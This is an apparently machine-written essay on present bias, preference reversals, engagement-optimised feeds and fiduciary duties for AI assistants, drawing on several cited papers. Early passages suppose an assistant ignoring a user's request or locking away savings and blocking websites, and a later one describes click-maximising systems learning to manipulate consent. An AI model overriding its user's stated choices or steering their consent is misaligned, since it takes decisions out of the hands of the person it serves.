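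In the second row, the lawyer is hungry and present-biased. Present bias can appear even over a period as short as half an hour. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, reports an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people chose some juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. From the long-run perspective, an assistant would help the lawyer by ignoring the request for a sandwich.

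In the third row, the lawyer follows the same rule throughout and waits for the cooked lunch if the wait costs less than 8. The wait costs 5 on a normal day and 12.5 on this one. If the assistant enforced Sunday's order, it would override a consistent preference because it didn't know a fact that the lawyer knew. It might also conclude that the lawyer lacks self-control and start locking away savings or blocking websites.

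To tell the two explanations apart, the assistant could ask on Sunday for two orders, one for a normal day and one for a day with a filing. If the lawyer keeps to both, time pressure explains the sandwich. If the lawyer changes the order on a normal day, present bias becomes more likely, although something else the assistant can't see may have changed.

Collecting many observations doesn't always remove this doubt. The analysis of the Chinese students assumed that surprises cancel out over many observations, but Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that this reasoning can fail. Suppose that on one day in five people have eaten too much, and the healthy snack is better for them by 5 units. On the other four days, the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day is coming should order the healthy snack, because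 a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 outweighs a four-in-five chance of losing 1. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, about half of all people order the healthy snack in advance, but only 20% choose it on the day.

Those are the proportions that Read and van Leeuwen found in a well-known 1998 experiment with office workers. Every change of mind goes towards the unhealthy snack, and nobody in the example is present-biased. (The paper has 38% of people switching, but a fifth of that group turn out to have overeaten and keep the healthy snack, so the figure should be about 30%.)

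Strack and Taubinsky prove that this is a general problem. They assume that, for a choice along a single scale, such as how much work to do now, people have one favourite point and like options less the further they are from it. Under this assumption, only a reversal that happens every time rules out consistent preferences. In another of their examples, people plan to split a task evenly between two dates, but when the first date arrives they choose to do only 45% of it then. These figures imply a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what people learned in between and how fast the work becomes tiring.

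The version of the paper published in 2026 adds that researchers can still detect inconsistency if they can measure how much people would pay for each option, using something whose value to them stays the same between the two dates, such as money in the distant future. In the snack example, a person who knows nothing in advance would pay 0.2 units to have the healthy snack. On the day, they would pay 1 for the unhealthy snack four times out of five and 5 for the healthy one the fifth time. The average is still 0.2 in favour of the healthy snack, even though most of the choices have switched. If the taste comes now and the harm to health later, a present-biased person would on average offer more for the unhealthy snack on the day than in advance. An assistant that asked on both dates how much the person wanted the snack would therefore learn more than one that only counted changes of mind.

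### Learning from clicks and viewing time

A platform that learns from clicks and viewing time mostly sees choices people make in the moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl because the guests have emptied it. Refilling the bowl is kind if it held salad, but if it held crisps, the guests may have been hoping the host would take it away.

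In their model, each item on a feed can appeal to an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Time spent on an item could have brought the user W elsewhere, which is the opportunity cost of time again. An item gives system 2 an average value of v until the user has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that they still want more. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one whether or not they have had enough. In the simplest version, the expected value of a visit works out as

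(v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The first part comes from the items the user wanted and the second from those they watched afterwards. With v at 2 and W at 1, some invented feeds compare like this:

| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Length of a visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More satisfying (q = 0.944, p = 0.5) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
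| More tempting (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More tempting still (q = 0.9, p = 0.92) | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 | −1.5 |

Both changes in the middle rows lengthen a visit from 11 items to 19, so a platform that measures only viewing time can't tell them apart. But one change nearly doubles the user's benefit from a visit, while the other removes almost all of it. In the last row, the user foresees that a visit will do them more harm than good, and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts. All of this can happen even when the platform's only goal is to make users happy, as it is in their model.

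W matters as much as the temptation does. On a free evening when W is 0.5, the same 19 items from the more tempting feed are worth 10.5 instead of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022) as evidence that people use these platforms more than is good for them. People induced to give up social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This seems inconsistent with the idea that hours of use measure benefit. But happiness is not the same as what people would choose on reflection, and an average over everything on a platform doesn't show which items people consume on impulse and which they value on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could find out by collecting even small amounts of other data and fitting a model that includes both systems. They also assume that system 2's preferences are the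 person's actual ones, which Krügel and Uhl would dispute.

### What an assistant owes the person it acts for

Lawyers, doctors and trustees act for people who can't supervise them closely. The law calls them fiduciaries and gives them duties of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests before their own, and care, which means doing the work competently. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out how designers could build AI systems that meet these duties. The designer establishes what the system is for and whom it serves, assesses those people's best interests, and then makes the system loyal to them. One argument for such duties is that no contract can cover every situation. This argument applies well to changes of mind, because a user who accepts the terms on Sunday hasn't said what the system should do if they want something different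 on Tuesday.

Loyalty rules out the worst case, in which a platform sides with the impulsive self because that self watches more advertisements. Benthall and Shekman warn that a system meant to maximise clicks can learn to get people to consent to things they don't understand, even if nobody designed it to do so. Their list of possible duties for AI assistants includes avoiding conflicts of interest, being open about what the system optimises, and asking the user for adequate input.

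It is less clear which of a person's conflicting choices a loyal assistant should follow. The closest existing rule may be the duty of impartiality, which covers trustees whose beneficiaries want different things. Trustees don't have to treat everyone equally, but they must not let self-interest or favouritism affect how they weigh the beneficiaries' interests. If we extend this rule to one person at different times, an assistant could favour either the plan or the later choice, as long as its reason concerns the person and not the company that runs the assistant.

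An assistant can often avoid deciding which choices show what a person wants by letting the person commit in advance, as with the gym membership that commits its owner to exercising. O'Donoghue and Rabin caution that making such a commitment doesn't prove present bias. People who buy snacks in small packets may be guarding against temptation, or may wrongly expect each time that they won't want much. A commitment can also go wrong when the demands on a person's time change. If the lawyer signs up for a cooked lunch every weekday, the assistant should ask whether that includes days when a filing is due.
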